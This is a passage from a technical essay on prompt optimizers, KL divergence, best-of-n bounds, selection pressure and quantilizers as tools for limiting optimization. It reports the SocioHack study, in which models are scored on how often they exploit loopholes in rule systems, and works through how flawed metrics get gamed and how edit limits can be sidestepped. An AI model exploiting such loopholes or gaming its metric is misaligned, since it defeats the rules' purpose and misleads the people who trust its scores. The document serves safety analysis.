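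The computation per rollout also differs, because GRPO computes weight updates while GEPA runs a model to propose new prompts. GRPO also needs access to the weights, so it can't be used on a closed model such as GPT-4.1 mini. On that model, GEPA raised the six-task average from 53.03 to 65.22, compared with 59.14 for TextGrad and 58.67 for MIPROv2.

### Sampling prompts without reflection

Some of GEPA's gain may come from trying several prompts and keeping the best. Chen tested this with a simpler search called DCPS. At each step, a frozen proposer receives a few random training examples and writes a prompt. The executor tries the prompt on a fixed set of validation tasks, and DCPS keeps it if it scores higher than the best so far. The proposer never receives earlier prompts, scores or failures. DCPS is close to APE, and Chen uses it as a control to find out what the extra components of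 newer optimizers add.

On GPT-4.1 mini, DCPS and GEPA both averaged about 61.1 across the same six tasks. DCPS used an average of 1,761 rollouts per task and cost $7.70, while GEPA used 3,936 and cost $11.34. On HotpotQA, DCPS's 1,020 rollouts were enough to score only 20 prompts on 50 questions each.

The two methods tie on average but differ by task. GEPA was 6 points ahead on HotpotQA and also led on LiveBench-Math, while DCPS made up the difference on IFBench, PUPA and HoVer. The HoVer result supports simple sampling less than the average suggests, because Chen reports an extended DCPS run there after a small one did poorly. The extended run used 7,068 rollouts, about as many as GEPA. Increasing the budget after a weak result favours DCPS, the control, and the tie comes from a single random seed. Still, sampling a few dozen prompts seems to recover much of the benefit on tasks that mostly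 need clear instructions.

NPO, the optimizer introduced in *Naive Prompt Optimization* (Chang and Chen, 2026), maintains a single prompt instead of a population. A teacher model (the proposer) repeatedly revises the prompt after reading feedback from rollouts. NPO did as well as GEPA or better with fewer rollouts, and its advantage grew with stronger teachers. In interactive games, NPO and GEPA performed about equally, while GRPO did better on some tasks that Chang and Chen consider less suited to prompt optimization.

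This seems to conflict with GEPA's own test of selection rules, in which always building on the top scorer gained only half as much as Pareto sampling. The strength of the proposer may explain the difference. In Agrawal and colleagues' runs on Qwen3 8B, the same small model also wrote the prompts. A weak proposer makes more bad revisions, so it helps to have other candidates to go back to. Chang and Chen suggest that strong reasoning in the teacher can partly replace a complex search, though they call their results preliminary.

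*RLPE* (2026) directly measures how much the proposer matters. Several models revised the same ten prompts, written by an untrained Qwen 3.5 9B, after reading records of what those prompts produced. The untrained Qwen's revisions gained 1.3 points on average, Claude Opus 5's gained 4.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol's gained 4.4. Revisions by a proposer trained with reinforcement learning to write prompts gained more than any of these. When each model revised its own prompts instead, the gains were at most 3 points on any benchmark, with one exception where the starting prompts were weak. Being good at writing prompts seems to help a proposer more than revising its own prompts does.

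Training the proposer is not always worthwhile, however. StablePrompt, an older optimizer, updates its proposer's weights with PPO, another reinforcement-learning method, while the executor stays frozen. Chen compared it with a version whose proposer was also frozen, using Gemma 1.1 7B, a small open model, in both roles. On text classification, the two versions' scores differed by no more than 0.4 points, and the frozen version cost about a third as much. Training the proposer added 1.8 points on a broad knowledge test and 2.3 on a set of open-ended generation tasks. On a third set of tasks, where the proposer must infer an instruction from examples, the trained version led by 4.4 points after 30 passes through the data. The frozen version closed that gap after 100 passes, so more sampling can sometimes substitute for training.

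Plain sampling can also be applied to answers, as in best-of-n. A prompt optimizer uses a few thousand rollouts once, while best-of-8 uses seven extra rollouts on every question and so exceeds GEPA's average budget after about 560 questions. Best-of-n also needs a scorer that works on new questions, whereas a prompt optimizer needs its metric only during the search.

### Finding loopholes with 60 rollouts

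The GEPA comparison gave the two methods very different budgets, but in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) gave every method the same 60 rollouts. They measured how well each method found loopholes in rules. This measure bears more directly on safety than benchmark accuracy does, because the behaviour that scores well defeats the rules' purpose.

Liu and colleagues' benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems. For the 32 Historical systems, they took real regulations and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. The 20 Synthetic systems have planted loopholes, and the 20 Fictional systems are the Synthetic ones rewritten to take place in invented worlds.

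The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, receives the rules and a scoring rubric and writes a plan that should score highly. The prompt contains no instruction to look for loopholes. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, identifies the plan's actions, predicts their consequences and works out how many points they earn. In the reinforcement-learning runs, the model writes six plans in each of ten rounds, and training updates its weights after each round. Whenever a plan exploits a loophole, the system adds a rule against that loophole to the next prompt.

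The main result is recall, the share of known loopholes that a method's plans exploit:

| Method | What changes during the search | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The weights, and the list of new rules in the prompt | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Best-of-n | Nothing; the model writes all its plans in one pass | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| EvoPrompt | A population of plans | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
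| Iterated prompting | The list of new rules in the prompt | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |

Liu and colleagues adapted the prompt optimizer EvoPrompt to evolve plans instead of prompts, so the name is misleading here. Their version starts with plans from best-of-n, combines and rewords them, and returns the best one. That plan answers one problem and is not an instruction that a developer could reuse. Iterated prompting does change the prompt, but only by adding rules, and it does not keep the prompts that score best. So none of the four methods is a prompt optimizer in the sense used so far, and the 7.8-point gap between reinforcement learning and EvoPrompt is not evidence that optimizing prompts finds fewer loopholes than retraining does. Testing that would require searching for an instruction that produces high-scoring plans, then comparing it with retraining at the same budget.

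The experiment does isolate the effect of changing the weights. Iterated prompting uses the same model as reinforcement learning and adds rules in the same way, but it never updates the weights. Reinforcement learning beat it by 18.4 points on the Historical set, 5.5 on the Synthetic set and 1.2 on the Fictional set. Liu and colleagues explain that real regulations contain several loopholes, so it helps to keep adapting after one has closed. The airline-ticket rules, for instance, have ten known amendments. In the other two sets, the exploitable behaviour clusters around planted loopholes, which a search can find early. Although best-of-n learns nothing between attempts, it did best on the Fictional set, 8.5 points ahead of reinforcement learning.

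Liu and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning scored 25 times as high as iterated prompting in one environment, about gaining engagement on social media, where iterated prompting never scored above 720. This ratio can't be carried over to other environments, because each score is in points that the rubric defines, and a social-media rubric that awards a point per thousand views has no natural upper limit. In longer runs on five other environments, the best scores ranged from 328 to 72,000. Iterated prompting is also the weakest of the alternatives to reinforcement learning on the Historical set. Across all 32 Historical environments, reinforcement learning found about 1.4 times as many known loopholes as iterated prompting and 1.1 times as many as best-of-n.

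### Three possible reasons for a gap

Retraining may beat a prompt search because no prompt could have made the frozen model behave as well, because such a prompt exists but the search missed it, or because the search could have found it but the feedback contained too little information. Wahi argues for testing these explanations separately. They have different implications for safety, because only the first limits what a better prompt optimizer could do.

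#### What a prompt can express

The best prompt a search finds sets only a lower bound on how well the best possible prompt would score, so a failed search can't show that no good prompt exists. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), a study of language models playing board games, used GEPA to improve Qwen3 8B. The best prompt raised the model's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, but left it well below one of the reference players. The study concludes that closing the gap requires changing the weights. That is plausible, since a page of advice rarely makes someone a strong player, but the study tested only one optimizer, and a different search might have found a better prompt.

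Prompt optimization and training can also work together. *P^2O* (2026) uses GEPA to evolve prompts for problems that are hard for a model while also training the model's weights. It beats GRPO alone by 21.5 points on AIME 2024 and by 11.0 on AIME 2025, and attributes the gain to reasoning ability that has moved into the weights. If so, the prompts brought out useful behaviour that GRPO alone missed, and training made it permanent. That would mean GRPO was limited partly by its search, even though changing weights allows more freedom than changing a prompt.

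#### How well the search finds it

*The Optimizer Is the Agent* provides a cleaner test of search quality. It compares GEPA with ReASearch, a single-agent optimizer, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write the prompts for both and giving both the same number of executor calls. It reports that ReASearch scored higher on the test set for every task, so GEPA had not found the best prompts for the frozen models. ReASearch tried ideas in smaller checks before running full validation, returned to earlier versions when a line of revisions failed, and considered the whole history when choosing the final prompt instead of taking the one with the top score. Some of its advantage may still come from better information rather than better search, because it can analyse failures in more detail than GEPA's fixed request allows.

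#### How much information the feedback carries

GRPO learns from right-or-wrong scores, which each carry at most one bit of information, so it needs many attempts to identify which part of an answer made the difference. GEPA's wide lead over GRPO was on HotpotQA and HoVer, where its feedback also lists the missing documents. Because the two methods also received different feedback, the comparison can't establish how much of that lead is due to searching over text instead of weights.

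Feedback can also reveal how answers are scored. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* tested GEPA with a DeepSeek reasoning model on MATH-500, a set of maths problems. The share of exactly matching answers rose from 85.2% to 90.8%, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0047), although the study covers only one optimization run. The winning prompt includes rules about answer format, such as giving exact values instead of decimals, which the model could not work out from mathematical skill alone. Some answers that had been nearly right then counted as correct.

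An experiment by Agrawal and colleagues on writing code for AMD's neural processing chips gives a rough idea of how much information alone can contribute. They measured how fully the code used the chip's vector units. When GPT-4o made up to ten attempts at each program, with compiler errors as feedback, its best attempts averaged 4.25%. Letting it look up passages from technical manuals raised this to 16.33%. With a single prompt from GEPA, it reached 26.85% without lookup, because GEPA's feedback during the search had included relevant passages from the manuals and the proposer could write the useful parts into the prompt. Access to the manuals could therefore account for more than half of the improvement over repeated attempts. The rest includes an unknown amount of overfitting, since GEPA searched on the same programs it was scored on.

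## How far a found prompt moves the model's behaviour

Benchmark gains show whether a search worked, but they are a poor guide to how much the prompt it found changes the model's behaviour. Two prompts might each add five points, one by fixing the format of a few answers and the other by changing nearly every answer. KL divergence measures the change in the model's answers regardless of the score. Here d is the KL divergence of πₚ from π₀, averaged over inputs, where p is the found prompt.

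### Estimating the divergence

Nobody can compute this number exactly for a modern language model, because the sum runs over every text the model could write. The usual method estimates it from samples:

1. Collect inputs that represent the task, such as a few hundred emails.
2. Generate a reply to each one with the found prompt in place.
3. Add up the log probabilities of the reply's tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time), first with the found prompt in front of the email and then with the seed prompt.
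4. Subtract the seed total from the found total, and average the differences over all the replies.

*Prompts have evil twins* (2023) uses this estimate of the KL divergence as its distance between two prompts. Suppose one reply has a log probability of −40 under the found prompt and −46 under the seed prompt. It contributes 6 nats to the average, because the found prompt makes it about 400 times more likely. A second reply, with log probabilities of −38 under the found prompt and −37 under the seed prompt, contributes −1. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that an average over a handful of replies can be negative even though the true divergence can't be.

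At each position in a sampled reply, their remedy compares the two models' full next-token distributions, rather than only the probabilities of the sampled token, and computes the exact divergence for that step. Each step contributes zero or more, so the estimate can't be negative. They tested this on GPT-2 before and after training it to write positive film reviews. The divergence averaged 6.76, and with one sampled review per prompt, the remedy cut the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.16 to 0.11. A popular shortcut that also rules out negative values did much worse, giving 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. It failed on negative reviews that the original model often wrote and the trained one hardly ever did. A found prompt that suppresses something the seed prompt often produced would cause the same problem.

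*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) draws every token from the model's full distribution when it estimates KL divergences, because common sampling settings that drop unlikely tokens would bias the estimates. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the estimate covers both, so a prompt that changes only the style of the reasoning can produce a large divergence without changing the answers.

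The main obstacle is getting the log probabilities that step 3 requires, which are for a given text under a prompt that didn't produce it. Anyone can compute these from a model with public weights. A hosted service that reports log probabilities only for text it has just generated provides half of what the estimate needs, and one that returns only text provides none of it. In those cases a firm can still count how often some behaviour occurs under each prompt. The two frequencies give the divergence for that one yes-or-no question, which is a lower bound on the divergence of the full replies.

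Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, compare models without generating text. They record the log probability that each model assigns to each response in a fixed set of prompts and responses. Half the average squared difference between two models' lists of values, after subtracting each list's mean, approximates the KL divergence between the models. Across eight models, the approximation's ranking of the distances closely matched the ranking from sampled estimates (a rank correlation of 0.94, or 0.83 in a larger test with 24 models). However, those tests compared models rather than prompts, and the approximation assumes that both distributions lie close to the one that the fixed responses came from. If a search finds a prompt that elicits behaviour unlike anything in the fixed set, the method could miss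 most of the shift.

### A ceiling on best-of-n

For best-of-n, there is a limit on the divergence that requires no measurement at all. Beirami and colleagues prove that for any input, the divergence of best-of-n from the model it samples is at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The limit is 0.19 nats for n = 2, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. It holds for any scoring rule that gives no two answers the same score.

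To derive it, we can line up all possible answers from lowest to highest score along a ruler from 0 to 1, giving each answer a length equal to its probability. Drawing an answer from the model is then the same as picking a random point on the ruler. Best-of-n picks n random points and keeps the rightmost.

All n points lie below v with probability vⁿ, so the rightmost one has density nvⁿ⁻¹ at v, where a single random point has density 1. The divergence between the two is the average of ln(nvⁿ⁻¹) over the positions of the rightmost point:

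∫₀¹ nvⁿ⁻¹ ln(nvⁿ⁻¹) dv = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln v) = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

since the average of ln v for the rightmost point is −1/n. That is the divergence between points on the ruler. Many points correspond to the same answer, and merging them can only lose some of the difference between the two distributions, so the divergence between answers is the same or smaller.

Earlier papers had treated the formula as exact. It is close to the true divergence when each answer is so unlikely that n draws almost never produce the same one twice, which is typical of long replies. It is far too high for the earlier model with two equally likely outputs, because the formula keeps growing with n while the true divergence levels off.

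The density nvⁿ⁻¹ is also never greater than n, so best-of-n can make any answer, or any kind of answer, at most n times as likely as it was. If a model does something dangerous in 1 out of 1,000 replies, best-of-16 can raise that to at most 16 in 1,000, even if the scorer rewards it every time.

### Why the ceiling does not cover a prompt

The formula holds only if all n answers come from the same distribution. A prompt optimizer samples and compares prompts instead of answers. If it keeps the best of 50 instructions, the formula limits how unusual that instruction can be among those the proposer writes, but not how much it changes the model's answers. A new prompt changes the probability of every answer, and a group of answers with a combined probability of 0.001 can rise to 1.

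Suppose the firm also has its model write the replies to its emails. Under the seed prompt, the model offers a refund in one reply out of 1,000. The search then finds a prompt with the line "Offer a refund in every reply", and the model does so every time. The probability of a refund offer rises from 0.001 to 1, which is a divergence of ln(1/0.001) ≈ 6.9 nats. This counts only whether a reply offers a refund. Since leaving out details cannot increase a divergence, the divergence between the distributions of full replies is at least 6.9 nats per reply.

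The divergence equals this minimum if the replies with refunds keep their old proportions among themselves. Beirami and colleagues prove this for a procedure that rejects answers until one passes a threshold. If a fraction w of the model's answers would pass, the divergence is ln(1/w). If the model follows the refund line only 95% of the time, the minimum drops slightly, to 6.4 nats.

The best-of-n formula reaches 6.9 nats at about n = 2,700. To move the model that far by selection, the firm would have to generate 2,700 drafts for every email, and even with a scorer that always preferred refunds, about 7% of the emails would have no draft that offers one. With the instruction in the prompt, the firm generates one draft per email. The proposer might write that instruction on its first attempt, so a search that tries only one candidate prompt can exceed the limit that applies to choosing among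 thousands of drafts. Training GPT-2 to write positive reviews moved it by about the same distance, but the comparison is rough because the model, task and reply length were different.

### Weights, selection and text in one framework

Wahi puts retraining, best-of-n and prompt search in a common framework and calls them three *substrates*: weights, selection and text. Each can reach a class of *policies* (ways of answering, such as πₚ) within a given budget of training, samples or prompt length. Selection can return only what the model actually draws. Retraining redistributes probability much more freely, but it rarely makes a strictly impossible output possible, since a language model normally gives every text a nonzero probability. Limiting prompt length leaves a finite number of prompts but does not usefully limit their KL divergence.

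The framework's main quantity is the *gap*, the average metric score minus the average task quality:

g(π) = average of R̂(x, y) − average of R(x, y).

If the metric's error, R̂ − R, always lies within an interval of width M, then

|g(π) − g(π₀)| ≤ M√(d/2).

The proof uses the fact that the average of a bounded quantity can change by at most its range times the *total variation distance*, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any set of outcomes. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most √(d/2). Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, use the same inequality to show that the gain in true quality from best-of-n also grows at most with the square root of the divergence.

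This bound is informative only for small shifts. When the metric and task quality both run from 0 to 1, M can be as large as 2. A prompt that moves the answers by 0.02 nats can then change the gap by at most 0.2. At 2 nats the bound reaches 2, the largest change possible on these scales, so it rules nothing out for the refund instruction, at 6.9 nats. Wahi also gives a version with a general curve for how large the metric's error can be at each distance, but using it requires first measuring that curve for a real metric.

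If one method can reach every policy that another can, the largest gap available to it is at least as large as the largest available to the other, because adding policies to a set can't reduce the largest gap in that set.

To conclude that retraining is at least as exploitable as prompting, one must show that every prompted policy can be reproduced by some setting of the weights. *Prompt Baking* (2024) describes a training method aimed at this. It adjusts a model's weights to minimize the KL divergence, token by token, between the model's distribution without the prompt and its original distribution with it. The match is exact only if the divergence reaches zero. Wahi leaves open whether retraining can reproduce every prompted policy for any particular architecture and training method. Even where it can, the result concerns only the worst policy in each class, and a search through the larger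 class of retrained policies may never find the worst one.

Wahi's paper is a single-author preprint with no new language model experiments. Its two results are short enough to check by hand, but they can't show how often a metric scores real prompts incorrectly.

### When the smaller shift does more harm

A method that stays closer to the seed prompt is not necessarily safer. Wahi gives a counterexample with three possible outputs, all with a true quality of 0. The metric mistakenly gives the second output a score of 1 and gives the others 0. The average score, and therefore its gap from the true quality, equals the probability of the second output.

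| Policy | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | KL from seed (nats) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Far | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.15 |
| Near | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.013 | 0.40 |

If a method can reach only the seed and far policies, its largest gap is 1/3, at the seed policy. If it can reach only the seed and near policies, its largest gap is 0.4, at the near policy. The far policy is about twenty times as far from the seed as the near policy is, but it moves away from the output that the metric overrates. The bound holds in both cases. For the near policy, it allows the gap to change by 0.08, and the actual change is 0.07.

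A larger example has five outputs and two flawed metrics. Metric A overrates outputs d and e, which are rare and poor. Metric B overrates output a, which is worthless but makes up half of what the model produces.

| Output | Seed probability | True quality | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
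| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Wahi runs three procedures on these numbers. The first stands in for retraining and multiplies each output's probability by e^(λ × score), with λ up to 20. The second is best-of-n, with n up to 4,096. The third stands in for a prompt and can tilt the probabilities only along one fixed direction, towards c, d and e or back towards a, and up to a set strength. Average quality starts at 0.31. The table shows each procedure at its largest setting. The divergences and the values that Wahi doesn't print are calculated from the same distributions.

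| Metric | Procedure | Average score | Average quality | KL from seed (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reweighting | 0.92 | 0.40 | 2.66 |
| A | Best-of-4,096 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 5.30 |
| A | Prompt stand-in | 0.79 | 0.60 | 1.22 |
| B | Reweighting | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| B | Best-of-4,096 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| B | Prompt stand-in | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.44 |

Under metric A, pressure improves quality at first. Best-of-n shifts probability from the worthless output a to the good output c, and quality peaks at 0.68 with n = 8. With more draws, it finds the rare output e almost every time, and quality falls to 0.10. Reweighting similarly peaks at 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. The prompt stand-in ends with the highest quality of the three because it isn't flexible enough to put all the probability on e.

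That inflexibility gives no protection under metric B, because the output to exploit is already common and a modest tilt towards it removes nearly all the quality. The prompt stand-in moves only 0.44 nats under metric B, compared with 1.22 nats under metric A, where it nearly doubles the average quality. Wahi chose the tilting rule for convenience and doesn't claim that real prompts work this way. But the same arithmetic applies to real prompts, so their distance from the seed prompt doesn't indicate whether the search can reach the outputs that the metric overrates.

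### Interpreting a measured divergence

A large divergence may be harmless. Suppose the found prompt tells the model to answer in French. Under the seed prompt, it would have answered an English email in French once in a million replies. The divergence is then at least 13.8 nats, twice as large as in the refund case, but the change does no harm if the customers read French.

A small divergence gives some reassurance because it limits how much any behaviour can change. At 0.01 nats, Pinsker's inequality implies that no kind of answer can become more than about 7 percentage points more common, averaged over inputs. That would be good evidence that a new prompt hasn't much changed the model's usual tone or its rate of refusals, but the bound is far too loose to rule out a harmful increase in a rare and serious failure.

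Averaging can also hide a failure. Suppose one email in 1,000 reports a gas leak, and the found prompt lowers the chance of an "urgent" label on those emails from 99% to 1% but changes nothing else. The divergence is 4.5 nats on a gas-leak email but averages only 0.0045 over all emails, which looks like no change. A firm that computes the divergence anyway should therefore sort its emails by divergence and read the replies to those with the highest values, though this will catch the failure only if the sample includes a gas-leak email.

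KL divergence can show where a model's behaviour changed and sometimes rule out a widespread change. It doesn't measure whether the change is an improvement, so that requires a separate judgement of task quality.

### Limiting edits is not limiting behaviour

The KL penalty in reinforcement learning directly penalizes how far the model's answers move. Prompt optimizers have looser counterparts, such as SkillOpt's cap on edits per step or a limit on prompt length. These rules constrain only the prompt's text, and the six-word refund instruction would satisfy almost any of them while moving the replies by 6.9 nats.

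Wahi lists several ways around such limits, even when the aim is only to control the text. One edit can replace a large block, and a limit per step allows any amount of change over many steps. A short rule can encode an identifier from the test cases or introduce a shortcut that exploits the metric everywhere. Limits on text are still useful because they make each revision easier for a person to review. Wahi recommends recording the total length, the number of added examples, the cumulative change and any reuse of evaluation material. Wahi also recommends measuring how behaviour drifts on a separate set of inputs, since an edit count can't replace that measurement.

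A prompt search could enforce a real limit on behaviour by discarding every candidate whose estimated divergence exceeds a threshold. This need not take much extra computation if the log probabilities are available. The search already generates answers under each candidate to score them, so it would only have to compute the probability of those answers under the seed prompt. But a strict threshold would reject the French prompt along with the refund prompt, and it would accept the prompt that mislabels gas leaks.

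### Best-of-n on top of a found prompt

Many products combine methods. The firm might install its found prompt, generate 16 drafts for each email and let a judge choose one. The best-of-n ceiling still applies, but it now limits the distance from the model with the found prompt, since that model writes the drafts. The total distance from the seed prompt can exceed the sum of this ceiling and the found prompt's own divergence, because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that going from one point to another by way of a third can't be shorter than going directly.

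The refund example shows how badly the sum can fail. Suppose this time that the found prompt raises the rate of refund offers from 0.1% to only 10%, that the judge always prefers a draft that offers a refund, and that the replies are otherwise unchanged.

| Set-up | Replies that offer a refund | KL from the seed prompt's replies (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt, one draft | 0.1% | 0 |
| Seed prompt, best of 16 | 1.6% | 0.03 |
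| Found prompt, one draft | 10% | 0.37 |
| Found prompt, best of 16 | 81% | 5.15 |

Best-of-16 selection shifts the replies 1.42 nats from those the found prompt produces on its own. Adding the prompt's 0.37 nats gives 1.78, about a third of the true total. The prompt made the behaviour common enough for selection to find it nearly every time, and neither change looks alarming when measured alone. If the firm later trains a model on the chosen replies, which Wahi notes can happen in such pipelines, the behaviour also becomes part of that model's weights.

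Adding the KL divergences from two prompt changes can give the wrong total, even when both changes are small. Oyama and colleagues tested 552 models with "Let's think step by step." appended to the prompts, with the prompts repeated, and with both changes together. The shift from both changes was close to the sum of the two separate shifts, with a median error of about 6%. They divide the error by a quantity that also includes each model's distance from the average model, so the error relative to the shift alone may be larger. These shifts are movements in a space of log probabilities, and KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the distance moved. Two equal shifts in the same direction therefore give about four times the divergence of one, while two in opposite directions cancel out. They tested only these two changes, so the shifts from other pairs of edits may not add up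 as closely.

Limits do add in one case, when a system applies best-of-n repeatedly within a single reply, drawing several candidates for the next block of text and keeping the best before moving on. Beirami and colleagues prove that the limit for the whole reply is the best-of-n limit for one block times the average number of blocks. The limits add because every candidate comes from the same frozen model with the same prompt. With n = 8 and ten blocks, the limit rises from 1.2 nats to 12.

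For the combined product, the firm has to compare the final replies with those the seed prompt would have produced. The log probability of a reply that a judge picked from 16 drafts is hard to compute, but the firm can count refunds in both sets of replies and use the two frequencies to get a lower bound on how far the behaviour moved.

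## How much selection went into a prompt, and what that does to guarantees about imitators

A prompt's KL divergence is the same whether the prompt was the proposer's first attempt or the best of a thousand, but the number of attempts matters for arguments about imitators. The usual argument is that an imitator *rarely* does something harmful, and a search loop can find rare behavior by trying often enough. It is therefore worth measuring how much selection went into a prompt as well as its KL divergence.

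### Bits of selection

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) defines the usual measure, which is in bits. Optimization power is log₂(1/p), where p is the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as preferred as the one that occurred. Hitting a one-in-a-million target therefore takes about 20 bits.

Prompts are ranked by the metric, and a sensible baseline is the prompts the proposer writes before it receives any scores. If one in 32 of those would label 41 or more of the firm's emails correctly, a prompt that scores 41 represents 5 bits of selection.

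The best of N independent proposals is usually about as good as a one-in-N proposal, so picking it takes about log₂ N bits. *The power of selection* (2022), an essay on choosing the best of many random samples, shows that for large N the best one reaches the one-in-N level about 63% of the time. Lucky runs raise the average slightly, so for N = 50 it is 6.5 bits rather than the 5.6 given by log₂ N. APE's default run therefore involves about 6 bits of selection. Drawing 1,600 independent proposals, as many as OPRO can make, would involve about 11 bits.

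Selecting for a large number of bits is impractical with independent sampling. John Wentworth illustrates this with hiring in *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* (2021). Finding someone who passes k independent one-in-two tests means testing about 2ᵏ people, which exceeds the world's population when k is about 34. Training someone in k skills, by contrast, takes time proportional to k. An optimizer that builds on its survivors can avoid the exponential growth in a similar way. Ten rounds of best-of-8 can accumulate 30 bits with 80 proposals, provided that each round keeps what the earlier ones gained, while independent sampling would need about a billion.

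Selecting each part separately also yields higher scores than selecting among complete samples. *The power of selection* assumes a score that is the sum of independent, normally distributed parts. The best of 100 complete samples is about 2.45 standard deviations above average, roughly a one-in-140 result. If two parts account for two thirds and one third of the variance, taking the best of 100 for each part reaches about 3.5 standard deviations, or one in 4,300. This takes twice as many samples but adds about 5 bits of selection, whereas doubling the number of complete samples would add one. An optimizer that improves each module of a program separately can benefit similarly, though module scores seldom add up so neatly.

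The number of bits depends heavily on the baseline. Measured against random strings of letters, any readable instruction would represent hundreds of bits, nearly all of them from the proposer's training and not from the search. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that the measure doesn't account for the number of trials. Another later separated *power*, how unlikely the result is, from *effort*, how much searching went into it. When the proposer is the baseline and its proposals are independent, power and effort roughly agree, because N trials yield log₂ N bits, but they diverge once the proposer learns from feedback.

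### What a guarantee for an imitator says

The best-specified guarantee comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, in which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda construct an unusually cautious imitator. It keeps many models of the demonstrator and updates their probabilities as it observes the demonstrator's actions. At each step, it takes the few most probable models and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. When these models disagree, the resulting probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator defers to the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

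In their toy example, the demonstrator chooses restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, who quit if the choices stop matching their tastes. The imitator handed about 487 of 32,768 time steps to the demonstrator on average. No client quit in 20 runs.

Their theorem bounds the probability of events that would be unlikely if the demonstrator acted throughout, but the bound shrinks very slowly. For an event with probability p under the demonstrator, it eventually falls in proportion to 1/(log 1/p)³. A small case might have 100 steps, two possible actions, a prior probability of 1/10 on the correct model and a cut-off of 1/100 for dropping improbable models. The bound is then below 1 only for events that the demonstrator would cause less than once in about 10⁷⁴⁰⁰ runs. The imitator may also drop the correct model at some point, with probability up to 10% in this case, and then the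 theorem gives no guarantee.

The construction gives a much better bound for a single decision. Suppose the imitator writes a whole prompt as one action, and a human prompt engineer would write a dangerous one with probability 1 in 20,000. As long as the correct model is among those the imitator considers, the lowest probability those models give a prompt can't exceed the human's, so the imitator writes a dangerous prompt with probability at most 1 in 20,000. It may also hand over to the human, who may write a dangerous prompt, and this adds at most another 1 in 20,000, for a total of at most 1 in 10,000. Over many steps, such factors of up to two can multiply, so long sequences are harder to bound.

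These guarantees require that the true demonstrator is among the models considered, that the environment responds the same way whoever chose the action, and that a demonstrator is available to take over. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda say the first requirement is often unrealistic. A frozen language model meets none of the three requirements by default, and it doesn't use their cautious rule. Any figure such as 1 in 10,000 is therefore an assumption about the proposer that their theorem doesn't establish.

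The executor raises a further difficulty, because the guarantee compares the imitator with a demonstrator in the same situation, and a stored prompt is part of that situation. A human support agent instructed to offer a refund in every reply would do so, and so would a faithful imitator of that agent. The guarantee then holds without ruling anything out.

### Choosing among independent proposals

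Call a prompt dangerous if the executor would do some specified harm under it, and let δ be the probability that any one proposal is dangerous. The loop can store a dangerous prompt only if it has at least one to choose from. The chance that N proposals include at least one is no more than the sum of their separate chances, so

probability of storing a dangerous prompt ≤ N × δ.

This bound follows from elementary probability and is not a published result about prompt optimizers. It covers the worst case, where the metric scores a dangerous prompt highest whenever one turns up. With N = 50 and δ = 1/10,000, the chance of selecting a dangerous prompt is at most 0.5%. If the metric's scores were unrelated to danger, the chance would stay at 0.01%, and if the metric penalized danger, the chance would be lower still.

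Each bit of selection doubles the ceiling, as it does for answers in best-of-n. The ceiling is 16% with 1,600 independent proposals and 100% with 10,000, at which point it no longer guarantees anything.

Estimating δ is harder than doing the multiplication. If a firm tests 30,000 proposals and finds none dangerous, it can conclude with 95% confidence that δ is below about 1 in 10,000. That is many more proposals than the search itself would use, and the test also has to detect dangerous proposals reliably.

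### Quantilizers

A similar factor appears in a proposal for limiting optimization. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Jessica Taylor's work on *quantilizers*. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks them by expected utility and draws one at random from the top 10%, or some other fraction.

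Taylor shows that the expected harm of drawing from the top 10% of actions is at most ten times that of drawing from the base distribution, and at most a hundred times for the top 1%. This is because an action in the top tenth becomes ten times as likely and every other action's probability drops to zero, so the average of any measure of harm that can't be negative rises at most tenfold. MIRI reports that no strategy with the same cap on expected harm does better.

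A prompt optimizer could use the same idea by scoring 50 independent proposals and storing one of the top five at random. A dangerous prompt must then score in the top five and be chosen from them, which has a one-in-five chance, so the upper bound on the chance of storing one falls from N × δ to N × δ/5, or 0.1% in the example. The firm gives up the difference between the best score and the average of the top five, which may be small.

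The protection depends on how rarely the base distribution produces dangerous proposals. If one proposal in 20 is dangerous, a tenfold increase allows up to a 50% chance of storing one. MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One possible reason is that the increases multiply, so five successive choices from the top 10% can make a particular sequence of actions 10⁵ times as likely.

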